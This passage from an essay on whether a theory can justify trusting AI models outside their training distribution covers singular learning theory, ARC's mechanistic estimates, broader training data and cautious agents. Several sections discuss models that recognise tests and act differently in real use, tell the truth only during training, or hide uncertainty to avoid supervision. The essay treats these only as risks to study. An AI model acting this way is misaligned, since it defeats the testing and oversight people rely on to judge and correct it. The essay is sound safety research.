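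Sullivan is mainly concerned with scientific understanding, and a claim about what may be a sign of cancer is too weak for a clinic that wants to know how many cancers the network will miss. Her account is still relevant to new settings, because she also counts using a model on data unlike its training data as an idealisation. If the network's training images showed hardly any patients with dark skin, a clinic that uses it on such patients is treating them as if they were like the patients in those images. Whether that is harmless depends partly on how melanoma looks on dark skin, which dermatologists can study without the network.

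## What a theory of confidence in extrapolation would need

A clinic can ask a dermatologist whether its patients differ from the training patients in a way that matters, but no comparable expert can say what a language model will do with a request unlike any in its training data. This is one reason some researchers want a general theory.

### The case for a theory

In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson argues that alignment is, from a certain perspective, a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist in building biological weapons. That answer may reflect how the model will go on acting, or the model may have recognised a test and given the answer its testers wanted. Both explanations fit the test results, and Aaronson asks how anyone could begin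 to tell them apart without theorems about what a model does on prompts unlike its training prompts. He describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and fears that ideas with only empirical support "will stop working when it counts".

The alignment researcher Leo Gao has a similar complaint about specific proposals, many of which he says rely on OOD generalisation that nobody has explained. For example, developers may reward a model for good answers to questions they can check, and hope that it also answers well where they cannot check. Or they may train one model to explain what another is computing, using only questions whose answers they already know, and then trust its other explanations. Gao would like each proposal to avoid relying on such generalisation, to show that it relies on it less than rival proposals do, or to test the generalisation and understand it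 deeply.

Some safety failures fall outside this description. Plaut, who also treats safety largely as a matter of generalisation, excludes faults that developers saw in testing and did not fix, as well as harm from interactions between agents that would each behave safely alone.

### Seven requirements

A useful theory would first need a way to describe shifts, because "out of distribution" covers very different cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses forks as an example. If the training forks have three or five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between training examples. If they have three to five tines, a six-tined fork is outside the training range in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is new in several respects at once. A network would probably cope better with the first of these than with the last. The theory would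 also need to separate differences that matter from those that do not. The discrepancy does not do this, since it can treat a changed corner pixel as the largest possible shift.

The theory also has to determine which of the functions that fit the training data the model has learned. A guarantee that covers both rule A and rule B must allow for an error of 100% on yellow-pixel photographs. A stronger guarantee requires showing that training would not produce rule B, or inspecting the trained model and establishing that it does not follow that rule.

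Users must be able to check the theory's conditions before they rely on the model. They usually cannot check the joint error or Ye and colleagues' expansion function without data from the new setting, so they face the extrapolator's circle again. If Norton and Reiss are right that such inferences depend on local background knowledge, the theory will need some conditions that a specialist can judge, as a surgeon can judge whether aspirin affects bleeding.

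A theory of confidence in extrapolation should give a number with a stated degree of confidence. A hospital weighing the harm of missed diagnoses can use "with 95% confidence, the error rate here will be below 8%", but not "this model is robust". Such claims need to be calibrated across new settings as well as across new cases from a familiar one.

A theory could be calibrated by claiming only that every error rate lies between 0% and 100%, so it also has to give informative answers, at least in easy cases. We expect a good classifier of cats and dogs to still work when one corner pixel changes, but neither the discrepancy bound nor an abstention guarantee ensures even one correct answer on such photographs. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues does better, but only if someone has already chosen the right features.

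The theory should also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It is easy to explain a model's failure afterwards by saying it learned a shortcut, or its success by saying it learned the simple rule. Researchers can call either rule simple if they choose the features used to describe it after seeing the result. A fair test would fix the features and the measure of simplicity, predict the model's accuracy after a specified shift in the data, and only then measure that accuracy.

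Finally, the theory has to work for a model that can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If the cases in real use come from the same distribution, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. But the model may be able to detect whether it is being tested, and this feature, like the red pixel, has the same value in every test. A model whose behaviour depended on this feature could pass ten million more tests and still fail in use. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit research group, asserts that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". It offers no data for this strong claim, but a theory meant for safety cannot assume the claim is false.

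### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory, which addresses which function a learner picks. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it on the data. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, written $\lambda$ like the joint error but unrelated to it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's shrinks like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ gets smaller.

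For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its loss exceeds the minimum by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the excess is only $w_1^2$, because $w_2$ makes no difference to the loss, these settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A model with $d$ parameters and no such redundancy has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundancy can make $\lambda$ much smaller.

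According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh draws from the training distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about $\lambda/n$ when the number of examples $n$ is large. With 50,000 examples, a model with a million parameters and no redundancy would have an error of 10, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, while a model with $\lambda = 50$ would have an error of 0.001. A large number of parameters therefore need not prevent good generalisation. But *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that singular learning theory explains generalisation in neural networks at all.

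Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to alignment. They consider two regions of parameter space, each around a different solution. The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the region around solution $u$ is proportional to $e^{-F(u)}$, where, apart from smaller terms,

$$F(u) \;\approx\; nL(u) + \lambda(u)\ln n$$

and $L(u)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The quantity $F$ is called the free energy, and the learner favours the solution with the lower value. Suppose the behaviour the developers intend has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda = 50$, while a cruder shortcut has a loss of 0.011 and $\lambda = 10$.

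| Examples | Free energy of intended solution | Free energy of shortcut | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,215 | Shortcut |
| 527,000 | 5,929 | 5,929 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 11,138 | Intended solution |

The learner selects the intended solution once $0.001n$ exceeds $40\ln n$, at about 527,000 examples. With fewer examples it selects the shortcut, even though the intended solution fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training could produce a misaligned model even from data that specify the right behaviour perfectly.

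*Patterning* (2026) points out that when two rules fit equally well, only $\lambda$ matters. If $\lambda$ is 2 higher for rule B than for rule A, then after 50,000 examples the odds favour rule A by about $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion, to one. This is progress on Goodman's riddle as a question about learners, because $\lambda$ depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions and nobody has to choose a vocabulary in which to measure simplicity.

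The result covers only what training favours, which may not be the correct rule. If a yellow pixel marked deliberately swapped labels, rule B would be right, but the training photographs, losses and coefficients would all be the same. The favoured region may also contain networks that behave differently from one another. In the two-parameter example, $w_2$ could be a weight that affects the output only when the corner pixel is yellow. Its freedom to vary lowers $\lambda$, but networks with different values of $w_2$ would give different outputs for yellow-pixel photographs.

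The theory also may not describe ordinary training well, because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a solution that generalised, with a low estimated coefficient, before settling on one that memorised, with a higher coefficient. We would expect this order if further training acts like further examples. The simpler solution generalised here, whereas in the table it was the misaligned one. Researchers have since applied measurements from the theory to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the link between the local coefficient and generalisation is still supported only by experiments, without a theoretical guarantee. *slt for ai safety*, written by advocates of the theory, lists generalisation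 under distribution shift among the questions a science of AI safety has to answer.

One attempt to answer it is *From SLT to AIT*, which drops the assumption that the examples come from one distribution. It shows that a Bayesian learner's total loss, on any sequence of inputs, exceeds that of a good fixed predictor by at most a chosen tolerance plus the number of bits needed to specify that predictor in parameter space. Suppose rule A starts with a probability of 1/1,024 and rule B with the rest. Red-pixel photographs leave these probabilities unchanged. On the first yellow-pixel photograph, the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/1,024, a loss of 10 bits. That label then rules out rule B, so the learner's total loss never exceeds 10 bits, whatever photographs follow.

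But the bound requires the learner to receive the correct label after each prediction. A model whose parameters stay fixed in use is never corrected this way and would mislabel every yellow-pixel photograph. Even for a learner that keeps updating, ten bits allow one very confident mistake, so the bound is not enough if a single mistake can be catastrophic.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

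ARC tries to calculate from a trained network's weights how often it will behave in a given way. Suppose a developer has a program that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and wants to know the probability of a catastrophe on some distribution of inputs. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a case in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions and that they are independent can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the estimates.

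ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network. The term has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which ARC's Mike Winer speaks only for himself, explains the main idea as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is now 1. A mechanistic estimate is $100/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.0001, until someone finds a reason in the network why the other outputs should also be 1. This approach makes sense for a network that may behave well only on the inputs people test, though it would be unreasonable for an opinion poll.

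The calculations go layer by layer. For example, if a ReLU unit applies weights of 3 and 4 to two independent standard normal inputs, their weighted sum is normal with standard deviation 5, so we can calculate the unit's average output without running it: $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. In later layers the signals are no longer exactly normal, so ARC's algorithm also tracks correlations and higher-order statistics.

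ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is a mechanistic method that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, is on average at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Because trained networks have a great deal of structure, ARC hopes that such a method will do far better than sampling on them.

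The clearest success so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), which studies plain multilayer networks (MLPs) with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, although it often took longer to run. It could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times lower than sampling with similar compute could detect, with an error of less than 30%. But the method relies on random weights. Training creates structure that its approximations would miss, and ARC has not yet shown how to track that structure.

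If the method worked for trained networks, it would address extrapolation directly. An explanation showing that a network follows rule B would also show that its error equals the share of photographs with a yellow pixel, so the error would be 0% in training and 30% where 30% of photographs have one. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Someone who understood why its answers were good in training could predict when they would stop being good. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare outputs of small transformers because failures too rare to find in testing can become much more likely under a distribution shift.

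Even with a perfect explanation of the network, we would still need to know the distribution of future inputs and have a standard for which outputs are good. Winer is willing to learn about inputs from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to people. That is reasonable for past inputs, but future ones may differ. He considers the standard for outputs the most neglected part of ARC's plan. He adds that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate.

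| Requirement | Singular learning theory | ARC's mechanistic estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Language for shifts | None in the standard theory | Any input distribution that someone can specify |
| Which fitting function the user has | Answered for Bayesian learners, suggestive for gradient descent | Read from the trained weights, if the method can be extended to them |
| Conditions checkable before use | The coefficient can be estimated, but it concerns the training distribution | The weights are available, but future inputs have to be assumed |
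| Quantified, calibrated claims | Only for the training distribution | Average accuracy shown for wide random networks |
| Informative answers in easy cases | Not for new kinds of input | Yes for wide random networks, not yet for trained ones |
| Predictions that could fail | Yes, about which solutions training reaches | Yes, because sampling can check them |
| Models that recognise tests | Not addressed | The main aim, not yet achieved |

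ARC's programme comes closer to meeting the listed requirements, but mostly in its goals rather than its results so far. ARC's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but thinks there is less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is practical. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

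### Broader training data

A developer may not need a theory if better training data remove the problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training models on the decisions that matter most for safety, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, even if those decisions are unlikely to come up in the next product. It also recommends varying irrelevant details. In a 2016 project, researchers trained a flight controller in simulated rooms with widely varying walls, lighting and furniture, which greatly helped it fly in real ones.

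This approach can work with only a few examples, even when there are many possible rules, if the examples are well chosen. In the example with twenty constant features and more than a million rules, twenty new photographs, each with one of those features changed and the correct label attached, would eliminate every rule except rule A.

However, a rule that reverses the answer only when two particular features change together would still fit those twenty photographs. Ruling out every possible exception could take a photograph of each combination of features, about a million for each animal. The developer also has to know which features have been constant. Whether anyone is checking the model's answers is especially hard to vary, because developers cannot correct an answer without checking it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* says it is unclear how much the approach would help. It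 warns that if a few examples teach a model one goal and the rest of its training rewards another, a model that reasons well may decide it was mistaken about its goals.

### Measured regularities

Careful measurement may continue to be enough without a theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how a network's structure affects generalisation. The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data also gives far more precise predictions than the theorems that compare distributions.

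Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built early engines by trial and error. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to run the engines safely. This history supports their claim that practical knowledge can fail under extreme conditions. It also suggests that people can develop the theory after learning from accidents where they need it, which is acceptable only if the early accidents are limited.

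Establishing a regularity such as this line takes labelled data from the new setting, and the relation can reverse, as it did for the lymph-node images. A regularity found in tests also doesn't apply to a model that behaves differently outside them. Simon and colleagues want a theory that explains such regularities, and their open problems include predicting scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with the size of models and datasets. A theory that did this would not by itself justify a claim about a new distribution.

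### Whether a general theory is possible

Other critics think nobody will achieve the required understanding, and would rather put the effort into policy and safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Hendrycks (2025) and Yampolskiy (2020) for this view. Computer science gives it some support. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard, so no one expects an efficient method that works for every network. Winer adds that most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

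These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. ARC also plans to watch structure form during training, so that it would not have to rely only on decoding the finished weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to interpretability research that has found meaningful structure inside large language models, though they admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach. Aaronson has doubts about a conjecture by Paul Christiano that is closely related to ARC's work. Suppose a network has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance in a random network, such as always giving at least one positive output. Christiano conjectured that a short, checkable proof could then distinguish it from a random network. Aaronson suspects the property may instead hold "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

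Even if all justified extrapolation depends on local facts, a theory could state in general terms which facts would be enough and leave specialists to establish them, as Pearl and Bareinboim's does for causal effects. A theory of this kind could meet all seven requirements. This answers the more philosophical objection that dependence on local facts makes a general theory impossible. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation and Norton's account of induction both lend support to that objection, but they rule out a guarantee that assumes nothing about the new setting, not a theory that states which facts it needs.

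### Detecting shift and acting cautiously

Plaut accepts that training data often cannot settle what a model should do. A robot might learn to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients, then find a vase in the way in someone's kitchen. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot cannot work out which from its training data. Developers could add vases to the data, but they cannot add everything, and the world keeps changing. Plaut therefore wants agents to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or do something safe.

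This requires much less of a theory, because the robot only has to recognise that it does not know the answer. It can also make a system safer with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports that telling language-model agents they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harm, raised their safety by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03 points.

But the robot still has to generalise correctly about when to ask. If it asks about every mug of an unfamiliar colour, nobody will use it, and if it ignores small changes, it may ignore the vase. In CoinRun, elaborate detectors did no better than asking at random. The theorems on abstention and asking for help avoid this difficulty only by making further assumptions. Plaut also grants that a misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. He wants to prevent this by training agents to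 be uncertain about their objective, so that they have a reason to ask. His proposal therefore depends on agents remaining uncertain, and continuing to ask, in situations unlike those they were trained in.
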